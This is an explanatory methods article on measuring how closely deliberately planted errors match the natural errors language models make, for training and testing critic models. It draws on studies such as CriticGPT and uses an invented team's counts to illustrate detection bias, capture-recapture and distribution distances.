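# Measuring how closely planted errors match the errors language models make

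## What is compared, and for what purpose

A critic is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer, and points out errors in the answer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". These flaws range from a wrong step in a calculation to a syntax error in a program. Developers build critics because much of language model training relies on people rating answers, and people overlook errors.

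Training or testing a critic requires answers with known errors. These can be natural errors, which a model made while trying to answer correctly, or planted errors, which were added on purpose. The *generator* is the model whose answers the critic will check, and the *injector* is the person, set of rules or other model that plants the errors. Planting yields as many errors as the budget allows, each with a record of what is wrong, but they may not resemble the generator's own errors. If they don't, the critic may learn to look for the wrong things, or its score may be much lower on real answers than on planted errors.

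### Why plant errors at all

When a critic comments that a function mishandles empty input, someone has to decide whether the comment is right, usually a rater who needed help in the first place. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. When they asked people to criticise summaries, those who also saw a model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws, but they may have been accepting complaints that only sounded plausible. So the researchers included summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and had the writers state what the flaw was. Readers found the stated flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. Those models are now outdated, but a record of the error from the person who made it still gives raters something definite to check a critique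 against.

### The CriticGPT study

OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, was trained mostly on planted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the GPT-4 family to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Given a question and an answer, the critic quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. Almost all the questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, filtered to answers that were at least half Python.

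Paid contractors edited these answers to insert subtle bugs, a step called tampering, and described each bug as if they had found it in code review. They also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. Nobody enforced this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each critique included the known bug.

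Some of the tampered code became a test set of planted errors, "Human Inserted Bugs". Another test set, "Human Detected Bugs", contains natural errors from unedited ChatGPT answers to programming tasks. A rater in the ordinary pipeline had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

McAleese and colleagues tampered with code for practical reasons. Without a known bug, raters are swayed by a critique's style, struggle to verify obscure claims, and overlook problems that the critique also missed. Many unedited answers also contain no serious errors. Raters agreed with one another more on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on its other qualities. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both test sets, though this was measured only by an automated evaluation with GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings were the cause.

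They also acknowledge that the inserted bugs have a distribution "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, even though small classifiers struggled to tell tampered code from untouched code. The trained critic also learned to overlook error types that were rare among the inserted bugs. They suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, but leave that to future work.

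The detected set has its own defect, detection bias, which means that a natural error enters the sample only if someone or something found it. Here a person had to catch each bug, so the set omits the bugs that no rater noticed, which are the ones where a critic would be most useful. A comparison of OpenAI's two sets therefore mixes the difference between planted and natural errors with the difference between caught and uncaught ones.

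### A distribution over tasks, answers and errors

"Do the planted errors look like natural ones?" is too loose a question to measure. Write *t* for the task, *a* for the answer as the critic sees it, and *e* for the error in it, meaning its type, its place and its exact form. Planted examples come from one joint distribution, P(*t*, *a*, *e*), and the generator's own flawed answers come from another, Q(*t*, *a*, *e*). What one wants to know is how far P lies from Q. Either distribution splits into factors:

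P(*t*, *a*, *e*) = P(*t*) · P(*e* | *t*) · P(*a* | *t*, *e*)

Planted and natural errors can differ in which tasks they appear in, which errors appear in a given task, and what the rest of the answer looks like around the error. The first difference is easy to forget. Natural errors are concentrated in tasks that the generator finds hard, whereas a contractor can plant a bug in the answer to an easy one. Even if planted and natural errors have the same overall mix of tasks and the same overall mix of error types, the error types can be distributed differently across the tasks.

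A small case shows how. Imagine a team that holds 400 planted and 300 natural flawed code answers (the team, its numbers and the code are all invented). One task asks for the total of all sales from a start day to an end day, inclusive. A correct answer is:

```python
def total_sales(sales, start, end):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(sales)):
        if start <= sales[i].day <= end:
            total += sales[i].amount
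    return total
```

A generator might write `< end` in place of `<= end`, because much Python code treats the end of a range as excluded. The total then omits the last day's sales. An injector seeking an error of the same type might change the loop to `range(len(sales) - 1)`, which skips the last record in the list. Both are boundary errors in a fixed classification, so a count of types would record a perfect match.

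The two errors are quite different for a critic. To catch `< end`, it has to notice the word "inclusive" in the task and compare the code with it. The shortened loop looks wrong from the code alone. Models do make this type of error, but a competent model is unlikely to make it in such an ordinary loop. A critic that ignored the task could score well on planted errors of this sort and miss every natural one.

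Older work on bug detection suggests that this matters outside invented examples. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes an experiment in which all the bugs were variable misuses, where the code uses one variable and should use another. A detector trained on such bugs, planted at random places, found planted bugs almost perfectly. On real variable misuses from GitHub, its precision (the share of alarms that are right) dropped by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs found) by 56%, so matching the type was clearly not enough. Place was probably not the only thing that changed, because the code surrounding real bugs differs too. The real bugs were also made by humans, and the detector was far weaker than current models.

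### Training, estimating and ranking

How closely planted errors must match the errors language models make depends on what the planted errors are for. People use them to train a critic, to estimate its true detection rate (the share of known errors it finds), and to rank several critics. A set of planted errors can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another.

For training, matching the natural frequencies of errors seems to matter least. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a set of 20,000 examples for training a model that checks reasoning step by step. The errors that the templates produced most often were deliberately cut back, while rarer ones, such as circular references, were kept. A critic may never learn to report an error type that is missing from its training data, and a faithful copy of the natural frequencies would leave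 rare types nearly absent.

Planted errors can be necessary for training even when they match real ones badly. When He and colleagues trained a detector for variable misuse on real bugs alone, it flagged nothing. When they trained it on planted bugs alone, it found 35% of the real ones, but only about 3% of its alarms were right. Training first on planted bugs and then on real bugs, in realistic proportion to correct code, raised precision to 65% but lowered recall to 14%.

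Planted errors need to be broad in range and also occur in the contexts where the generator goes wrong. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that a small model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors but 20% of natural ones, although the injector could reproduce nearly all the natural ones exactly.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate and accidental errors from the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 introduced bugs into software either on instruction or by accident while trying to add a feature. The accidental bugs are natural errors in the sense used here. The researchers then took a 32-billion-parameter model that already had some training in bug repair and trained it further on about 1,200 successful repairs of either deliberate or accidental bugs. On SWE-bench Verified,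 a set of 500 real software problems, the model's score stayed at 49.9% after training on repairs of deliberate bugs and rose to 51.9% after training on repairs of accidental ones.

That is weak evidence in favor of natural errors. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same addition of accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. The accidental bugs were also harder to fix (Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, against 55% of the deliberate ones), so difficulty could explain the gain as well as naturalness. The result also comes from models that repair bugs, and may not apply to critics, which only have to point them out.

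Estimating a detection rate requires much more of the planted set. Let *d*(*t*, *a*, *e*) be the probability that the critic finds error *e*. The critic's detection rate on the planted set is the average of *d* over P, the distribution of planted errors, while the rate to be estimated is the average over Q, the distribution of natural errors. A mismatch between P and Q matters only because *d* varies from error to error. The estimate is too high if P puts more weight than Q on errors that are easy for the critic to find, and too low if it puts less. The planted set therefore has to match the natural errors in whatever makes them easy or hard to find, and in the same proportions. A set of flawed answers also cannot measure false alarms, which depend on how the critic treats correct answers.

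Critics can still be ranked correctly when the level of their scores is wrong, provided the error is about the same for all of them. Suppose there are only two error types, and that boundary errors make up 80% of a planted set and missing requirements 20%, while natural errors are split evenly between the two types. These figures are invented and separate from those of the team above.

| Critic | Finds boundary errors | Finds missing requirements | Rate on planted set | Rate on natural errors |
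|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 70% | 55% |

The planted set overstates the scores of critics A and C by 15 points each. Both estimates are poor, but A still beats C by the same margin on planted and natural errors. B is good at catching the kinds of errors the planted set lacks, so it ranks second on planted errors and first on natural ones. A ranking based on planted errors is therefore reliable only when the critics have similar strengths and weaknesses.

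The way an injector selects errors can also bias a ranking. OpenAI's contractors looked for bugs that a particular critic sometimes missed, using ChatGPT as the critic for part of the collection and an early CriticGPT for another part. This selection puts the critic used at a disadvantage. If that critic or a closely related model is also among the critics being compared, its score on the planted errors will probably be too low relative to the others.

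### When natural errors are scarce

One could avoid all this by using only natural errors, but there often aren't enough of them. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, describe this shortage at the travel company Expedia. They wanted to test models that judge whether a generated text, such as the summary of a customer's chat, stays faithful to its source. Their datasets came from production and contained only correct examples, so they had GPT-4o rewrite 1,393 correct sentences twice, once to contradict a fact and once to add a piece of outside knowledge.

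The authors argue that even a team at the start of development will lack negative examples if its system is well defined and its developers are competent, and that skipping the evaluation would be worse than running it on made-up cases. Developers routinely write artificial test cases for ordinary software. The authors acknowledge that the planted errors may not follow the distribution of "organic" ones, which would make it risky to draw conclusions from them, and they agree that organic errors are more valuable. But they point out that they tailored the instructions to each dataset, that their source texts had all the noise of real data, and that some of the planted errors fooled even GPT-4, the best judge they tested.

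The case for planting errors is sound. The reply to the objection is weaker, because an error can be tricky without being natural. Some of Jing and colleagues' examples do look like slips a model might make, as when a pool in a "sound proof room" moves to a "mostly sound proof room". Others don't, such as a sentence comparing a satisfied customer to Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees, and another likening a problem with a refund check to the technical difficulties of Apollo 13. Jing and colleagues found these funny and conceded that they might be too easy to catch. The odd comparisons are there largely because GPT-4o had been told to add unrelated knowledge. Noise in the source texts makes the tasks realistic, but it doesn't make the planted errors more natural.

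Natural errors will probably become scarcer as generators improve. Sonwane et al. expect that a strong model may one day stop breaking software when it adds features, which would end their supply of accidental bugs. Scarcity also makes planted errors harder to check, because a team with too few natural errors for training also has too few for the comparison. He et al. had 147,409 planted variable misuses to train on and 1,309 real ones in total. They trained on about half of the real ones and kept the rest for validation and testing.

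## Assembling two samples that can be compared

Planted and natural errors can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the injector. If the planted bugs are in answers to last year's tasks and the natural ones come from this year's model, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the tasks, the model or the injector. The hypothetical team from the previous section wants to know whether its contractors plant the sort of bugs its code model makes. It has to rule out other causes of a difference before it compares the two samples.

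### One generator, one pool of tasks

The natural errors should all come from one generator, because different models make different kinds of errors on the same task. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both long out of date. One task was to check each part of a claim against evidence. Both models were unfaithful to the evidence in about 45% of their answers, but GPT-4 broke an instruction in 5.7% of its answers and Llama 2 in 44.4%. A set of planted errors that matched one model's mix of errors would therefore not have matched the other's.

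The team also has to record the exact model version. Providers sometimes change which model a name such as "latest" refers to, and a sample collected both before and after the change mixes output from two models.

The team can get both samples from the same tasks by having the generator answer each task several times. The failed answers contain the natural errors, and contractors plant bugs in correct answers to the same tasks. McAleese and colleagues collected answers of this kind for another experiment by sampling ChatGPT on hard programming problems until they had both passing and failing solutions. If each task contributes one answer with a planted error and one with a natural error, P(*t*) is identical in the two samples, and any remaining difference is in the errors and the code around them.

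This design excludes tasks that the generator always solves or never solves, and the tasks it never solves may hold some of its most interesting errors. A team that wants to judge an existing planted set, including its easy tasks, should sample from that set at random and compare the tasks as well as the errors. The invented team uses only tasks that its model solves some of the time.

### Units, duplicates and held-out tasks

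A natural flawed answer often contains several errors, so the team must decide whether to count errors or answers. Counting errors uses more of the data, but errors in one answer aren't independent, because a single misreading of the task can cause three. The team then has to treat each answer as a cluster in its statistics. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a study of models reviewing manuscripts with planted errors. It groups the results by error, which gives 145 clusters, instead of treating every verdict as independent.

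The team in the invented example counts each answer once. Each planted answer has one bug. When a natural answer has several, the team picks one at random to classify, because picking the worst would make natural errors look more severe than they are.

Anyone who counts errors also needs a rule for when two people have found the same one. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one annotator marked 176 errors in a set of model-written summaries and another marked 154. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.199 under one matching rule and 0.340 under a more lenient one. The team should therefore write down its matching rule before seeing the results.

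Duplicates come from tasks that appear twice in slightly different words, and from contractors who plant the same bug in the same answer. The team keeps one copy of each. It also keeps errors that recur across unrelated tasks, because the repetition reflects how often the generator makes them. If the generator writes `< end` for `<= end` in thirty different programs, all thirty errors stay in the sample.

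Before anyone reads the answers, the team sets aside some tasks along with all their answers. People who have seen the data tend to invent error types and cleaning rules that fit it, so testing on the same answers would exaggerate their findings. Splitting by task also ensures that a classifier isn't tested on tasks from its training data.

Whoever labels the errors should see planted and natural answers mixed together, without being told which are which. If a model does the labelling, its prompt shouldn't include the expected number of errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.582 to 0.988 when the prompt included the expected count, but a rough measure of whether it had described the right errors stayed at 0.20.

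### Is each planted error an error?

For code, the first check is to run tests. The original answer should pass all of them and the altered answer should fail at least one. If the altered answer passes, the edit may be harmless. For example, replacing `range(len(sales))` with `range(0, len(sales))` doesn't change what the code does. But the tests may also be too weak. The shortened loop `range(len(sales) - 1)` passes any test in which the last sale falls outside the requested dates. Someone has to read these cases and either write a test that exposes the bug or discard the edit. The invented team's contractors planted 430 bugs. The team discarded 18 as duplicates and 12 as harmless, leaving 400.

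The answer also has to be correct before the contractor plants an error in it. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic objected, contractors who saw the objection found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differ because the critic selected the first, but some answers with planted errors will clearly also contain a natural error that nobody knows about, and a critic that finds it will get no credit.

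Tests can confirm an error in code, but not in prose. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* therefore plants contradictions, which a reader can confirm without expertise. For instance, it changes a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper's abstract to 2.5× and leaves the figure in the results unchanged. This method covers only a narrow range of errors, because it can't plant a false statement that the rest of the paper never contradicts.

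Other teams use a second model as the checker. *FormalRx* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors in mathematical statements written in a formal language. Of roughly 70,000 candidates, 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 of those passed a second model's check of the error label. Such filters are sensible, but they have to apply to both samples. If the natural sample keeps answers that don't compile, the comparison will show a difference that the filter created.

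### A generation step that failed silently

An entire set of planted errors can be worthless without anyone noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes such a case. Three models acted as judges, choosing between a correct answer and a false one. DeepSeek wrote both answers for a set of Turkish texts, and one judge, GLM, chose correctly 64% of the time on these, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

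When Gemini wrote the items instead of DeepSeek, GLM chose correctly every time, so something about DeepSeek's false answers seemed to be causing its errors. Ballı had taken the pattern, which appeared with 50 items and held with 500, for a weakness in Turkish.

The cause was that the code applied the same limit of five tokens (word fragments) to judging and to DeepSeek's writing. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but the limit cut off DeepSeek's false answers after about two words. Gemini's answers went through separate code without the limit. Ballı discovered the fault only by reading the raw items. Of these, 81% began with a truncated pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. None was a usable false answer. With separate limits for judging and writing, 98.8% were usable, and GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's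 items rose to 100%.

Ballı argues that larger samples, replication and controlled experiments can't reveal such a fault, because they measure the judges and not the items. Ballı is right about those checks, but the statistics did contain a clue. Ballı had already compared answer lengths, found about two words for DeepSeek and 45 for Gemini, and made the difference part of the explanation, reasoning that a short answer gives a weak judge little to evaluate.

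The validation protocol that Ballı proposes applies to every combination of producer, language and prompt template. Someone reads 15 to 20 raw items in full, before computing any statistics. The researchers then report the average length, the share of items identical to the correct answer, and the share that are fragments or open with a pleasantry. If the share of degenerate items rises above single digits, they fix the pipeline or drop that combination. The number of items to read follows from

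*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of faulty items and *C* the desired probability of seeing at least one. For *C* = 99%, that means 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are.

Reading 20 items will expose a fault that ruins a large part of the set, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Among the invented team's 430 edits, 12 were harmless, and a random 20 would include at least one of them only about 43% of the time. Finding rare faults requires a mechanical check on every item, which is easy when the planted error is an edit to an existing answer. Ballı used a script to change a number in each of 50 sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20 without reporting it. Comparing the output with the originals caught all 20. Such a comparison can only prove that the text changed, not that the change is an error.

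### Detection bias in numbers

Detection bias can distort the comparison. Suppose half of the generator's errors are easy to find and half are hard, and reviewers find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Out of 100 errors, they would collect 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones, so the sample would be 80% easy and 20% hard.

A planted set with the true 50/50 mix matches the generator's actual errors exactly, but its total variation distance from the sample (half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of proportions) is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. A planted set with the same large excess of easy errors as the sample would have a distance of zero, so it would wrongly appear to be the better match.

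More generally, if type *k* makes up a share *q*ₖ of all natural errors and reviewers find a fraction *r*ₖ of them, its share of the collected sample is

*q*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

This equals *q*ₖ for every type only if reviewers find all types equally often. Collecting more errors in the same way doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same 80/20 split.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

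Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers began using this method, called capture-recapture, for code and document inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

Suppose two reviewers check the same answers separately. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 of those errors are found by both. The first reviewer found 40 of the second's 50 errors, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all errors, the total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together they found 70 different errors, so they missed about five.

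The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. This assumption fails when some errors are hard for both to find. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors from before are easy and 50 are hard, and that each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and on average 32 easy errors and 2 hard ones are found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the reviewers found 66 errors, so the estimate implies that they missed seven or eight, when they actually missed 34. Errors that neither reviewer could find have no effect on the estimate.

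Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a disease from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low, and that assessing this dependence requires a third source. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used an estimator meant to give only a lower bound, because milder cases were expected to escape testing and reporting.

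Capture-recapture has a similar record in software. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that every model it used substantially underestimated the number of defects when there were fewer than four inspectors. A familiar criticism also applies to the evidence for the method. Walia and Carver (2008) pointed out in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that earlier evaluations had used documents with a known number of defects.

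Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If a stricter matching rule cuts the number of shared errors from 40 to 30, the estimate rises from 75 to 100. False alarms also raise it, so someone should confirm every reported error before calculating the estimate.

A person and a model may not work as independent reviewers, because they may look for different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. An overlap that small would produce a very high estimate of the total number of errors, but it may only reflect the difference in what the reviewers look for. A mixed panel is still useful for finding more natural errors, as long as it excludes the critic under test. Otherwise the sample will over-represent errors that critic can find.

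### Where natural errors come from

| Source | An error enters when | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports | a person notices it and can describe it | subtle errors, errors that require special knowledge |
| Failing tests | it changes the outcome of a test | requirements without a test, many security flaws |
| Repair histories | someone notices it later and thinks it worth fixing | minor errors, errors in code that people discarded |

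Rater reports are probably the most biased towards errors that are easy to notice. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, yet some didn't know the libraries involved. Failing tests don't depend on a reader's attention, so they are the better source for code. However, they don't show where the error is, and a faulty test can reject a correct answer. Repair histories include errors that both raters and tests missed, but a single change often mixes a repair with other edits, and it may be unclear whether a person or a model wrote the original code.

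Another option is to have experts check every answer, flagged or not. Kamoi and colleagues did this for ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 answers. One annotator examined each answer and another verified the result, which took 14 people about 90 hours. They removed only 3.8% of cases as too subjective or outside their error categories, and experts who repeated the task on a subset agreed closely with the labels. Checking every answer greatly reduces detection bias. However, Kamoi and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, and GPT-4 got more than half of them wrong, so although the errors are natural, their mix reflects those tasks rather than everyday use.

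Newer collections save labour by using models as annotators. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) gathers 3,600 passages from three models' answers to questions about tables, and about half of the passages contain errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled them using the correct answers. This is easier than finding errors without the answers, but passages whose errors the annotator misses are still labelled as sound.

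A bias in the first sample can also spread to cases modeled on it. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of errors in calls to software tools, adds 1,250 cases with the same error distribution as its original set. If the original set lacks hard errors, the added cases will lack them too.

The invented team takes its 300 natural answers from failing tests and rater reports, and records which source each answer came from. If the planted bugs resemble the errors from one source much more than those from the other, detection bias is a likely reason.

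## Comparing how often each type of error occurs

The hypothetical team now has 400 planted and 300 natural errors. The easiest way to compare them is to sort both samples by type and count the errors of each type. This doesn't require a critic, and the result is easy to act on. If the generator often leaves out requirements and the contractors rarely plant that error, the team can ask the contractors to plant it more often.

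### Choosing the types

Published classifications of errors in model-written code differ a lot in how finely they divide the errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) uses six broad types, including functional, stability and syntax bugs, based on Orthogonal Defect Classification, a general scheme for software defects. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) cites a narrower scheme by Tambon and colleagues, with types such as misinterpretations, missing corner cases and hallucinated objects, but criticizes many such schemes for fitting only one study, benchmark or programming language. A scheme made for human bugs may not fit model errors either, because Tambon and colleagues found ten bug patterns that differ from those in human-written code, according to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026).

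A borrowed classification usually needs changes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 pieces of model-written code that failed to compile or crashed. They started from a scheme based on 728 solutions to LeetCode problems. They dropped "syntax error" because it overlapped with narrower types, merged two kinds of type mismatch, and added missing imports and an "other" type. They left out code that runs but gives the wrong answer, because classifying it requires judging what the program was meant to do. That was sensible for their study, but a critic is most useful on such code, so the invented team can't adopt their scheme unchanged.

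*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) sorts failures by the exception Python raises. This is quick and leaves no room for disagreement, but any failed check in a test counts as an `AssertionError`, whether the model misread the task or got a formula wrong.

The alternative is to build a classification from the errors themselves. For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), three researchers took 200 reported issues from each of three coding tools, grouped similar ones and refined the groups until no major new category appeared. A team comparing planted and natural errors should mix the two before grouping them. If it used the injector's own operations as types, natural errors might fit none of them. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), for instance, plants faults in data pipelines with 21 fixed operators, and real incidents needn't match any of them.

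A language model can also propose the types. *PROBE* (2026), which compares bugs found by coding agents with bugs fixed by maintainers, gave Claude Opus 5 only the title and description of each bug in a sample of both. The instructions capped the share of bugs in any one type and discouraged very small types. These limits are useful, but they also affect how large a difference the count can show. The list of types may also change from run to run. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) tested this and found that different models produced similar common types, but a smaller sample recovered the original list only moderately well.

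The invented team writes its definitions using a separate pilot batch, so it can use all 700 answers for the count. It defines four types: logic errors, interface misuse (calling a function or library wrongly), missing requirements and edge cases.

### Labelling both samples the same way

Some errors fit two types. For example, writing `< end` instead of `<= end` mishandles a boundary, but it also ignores the word "inclusive" in the task. *FormalRx* resolves such overlaps with a fixed order of priority among the types. The invented team uses a similar rule and counts every boundary error under edge cases.

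The team hides which answers are planted and also ignores the error type the contractor intended, because an edit may produce a different one. The label check in *FormalRx* rejected about 6% of candidates. If planted errors kept their intended labels while a reader labelled the natural ones, a difference in the counts could come from the labelling.

Two people should label at least part of the data independently. Their raw agreement is hard to interpret, since they would sometimes agree by luck, especially if one type is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

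κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned types at random, in the same proportions as in their own labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the invented team's two labellers agree on 80% of the answers, and that each calls 44% of them logic errors, 20% interface misuse, 23% missing requirements and 13% edge cases. Chance agreement is 0.44² + 0.20² + 0.23² + 0.13², or about 0.30, so kappa is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. The team should calculate kappa separately for planted and natural errors and look at which types the labellers confuse. Overall kappa can be respectable even when the labellers can't tell logic errors from missing requirements.

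### The counts and three ways to compare them

After the labellers settle their disagreements, the invented team has this table:

| Type | Natural | Planted | Natural share | Planted share | Difference (points) | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 90 | 220 | 30% | 55% | +25 | 24.2 |
| Interface misuse | 60 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Missing requirement | 120 | 40 | 40% | 10% | −30 | 67.5 |
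| Edge case | 30 | 60 | 10% | 15% | +5 | 3.3 |
| Total | 300 | 400 | 100% | 100% | | 95.0 |

The generator's most common error is the one that the contractors plant least.

**Total variation distance.** Write *p*ₖ for the share of type *k* among planted errors and *q*ₖ for its share among natural ones. The distance is

TV = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ| = ½ × (0.25 + 0 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.30

*Synthetic Census Data Generation via Multidimensional Multiset Sum* (Dwork, Greenewald and Raghavan, 2024) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. In the example, that set is logic errors and edge cases, which together make up 70% of the planted errors and 40% of the natural ones.

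This distance is the best default because it shows how much the mix of error types can affect a critic's score. If the critic detects each type equally often in both samples, a distance of 0.30 means that its overall detection rate can differ between them by at most 30 percentage points. Reweighting the planted errors by type would remove that difference.

An interval shows how much the distance depends on the particular answers in the samples. The usual way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn task, and recalculates the distance. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the distances form the interval. The bootstrap should draw whole tasks because answers to the same task are not quite independent. If all 700 answers were independent, the interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.37.

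**Jensen–Shannon divergence.** This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two. With *m*ₖ = (*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ)/2,

JSD = ½ Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σₖ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

If a type has a share of zero in one sample, it adds nothing to that sample's sum. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. For the invented team, it is about 0.10. The total variation distance is about three times as large, but the two measures have different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. Some software reports the square root, here 0.32, or uses natural logarithms, so readers need to know the logarithm base and whether the square root was taken to interpret a published value.

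Jensen–Shannon divergence is preferable to total variation distance when the main worry is an error type that one sample lacks. Suppose two error types each make up 50% of one sample, but 55% and 45% of the other. The total variation distance is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if a type makes up 5% of natural errors and the injector never produces it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.002 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. The second mismatch is probably worse for training a critic, since the training data would contain no examples of that type.

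**The chi-square test.** The test asks whether a difference this large could easily arise if both samples had the same underlying mix. The two samples contain 160 missing requirements in total. If origin made no difference, 4/7 of them, or about 91, would be planted and 69 natural, but the actual counts are 40 and 120. For each cell of the table, the test squares the gap between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, divides by *E*, and adds up the results:

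χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* ≈ 95

A table with four types and two samples has 3 degrees of freedom, so a value above 7.8 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The difference is therefore real, at least for errors collected in this way. But chi-square grows with the amount of data. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, it would be about 950, while the distance would still be 0.30. Chi-square is therefore useful for testing whether there is a difference, but one of the other two measures should be used to report its size.

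The chi-square test also assumes that answers are independent. If each task contributes several answers, the team can instead shuffle the labels "planted" and "natural" within each task many times and count how often the shuffled data give a chi-square statistic at least as large as the real one.

Missing requirements account for 71% of the chi-square value. Because shares must add up to 100%, the shortage of missing requirements raises the shares of other types, which explains part of the excess of logic errors. If the team leaves out missing requirements and recalculates the shares, the distance drops from 0.30 to 0.11. The excess of logic errors is then smaller (61% against 50%), and there is a shortage of interface misuse (22% against 33%) that wasn't visible in the full table.

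### How the types and labels change the result

Suppose the invented team had put logic errors and missing requirements into one broad "functional" type, like the one in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*. That type would hold 70% of the natural errors and 65% of the planted ones. For the same 700 answers, the total variation distance would fall from 0.30 to 0.05, and chi-square from 95 to about 4 with 2 degrees of freedom, which is not significant at the 5% level. Merging types can never increase the distance, so a low value from a coarse classification is weak evidence of a match.

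Very fine types cause the opposite problem. Even two samples from the same source rarely have identical counts, and these chance differences add up. With *K* equally common types and samples of size *n* and *m*, the average distance between two samples with no real difference is roughly

0.4 × √((*K* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Randomly shuffling samples of 300 and 400 answers produces a distance of about 0.05 with four error types and 0.19 with forty, so any reported distance should come with the distance that shuffling produces. Using many narrow types also leaves some cells empty or nearly so, and the chi-square approximation becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below about five. The team can merge rare types, but only if it decides which ones before comparing the samples.

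*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) trained a model to write essays with the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make, then compared each error type's share of all errors in real and synthetic essays at each proficiency level. Most Jensen–Shannon divergences were below 0.25, and in one of the three collections most were below 0.10. The higher ones came mainly from the lowest and highest levels, which had the fewest essays, so small samples may explain some of them. The synthetic essays also generally had fewer errors per 100 words than the real ones, a difference that a comparison of shares doesn't measure.

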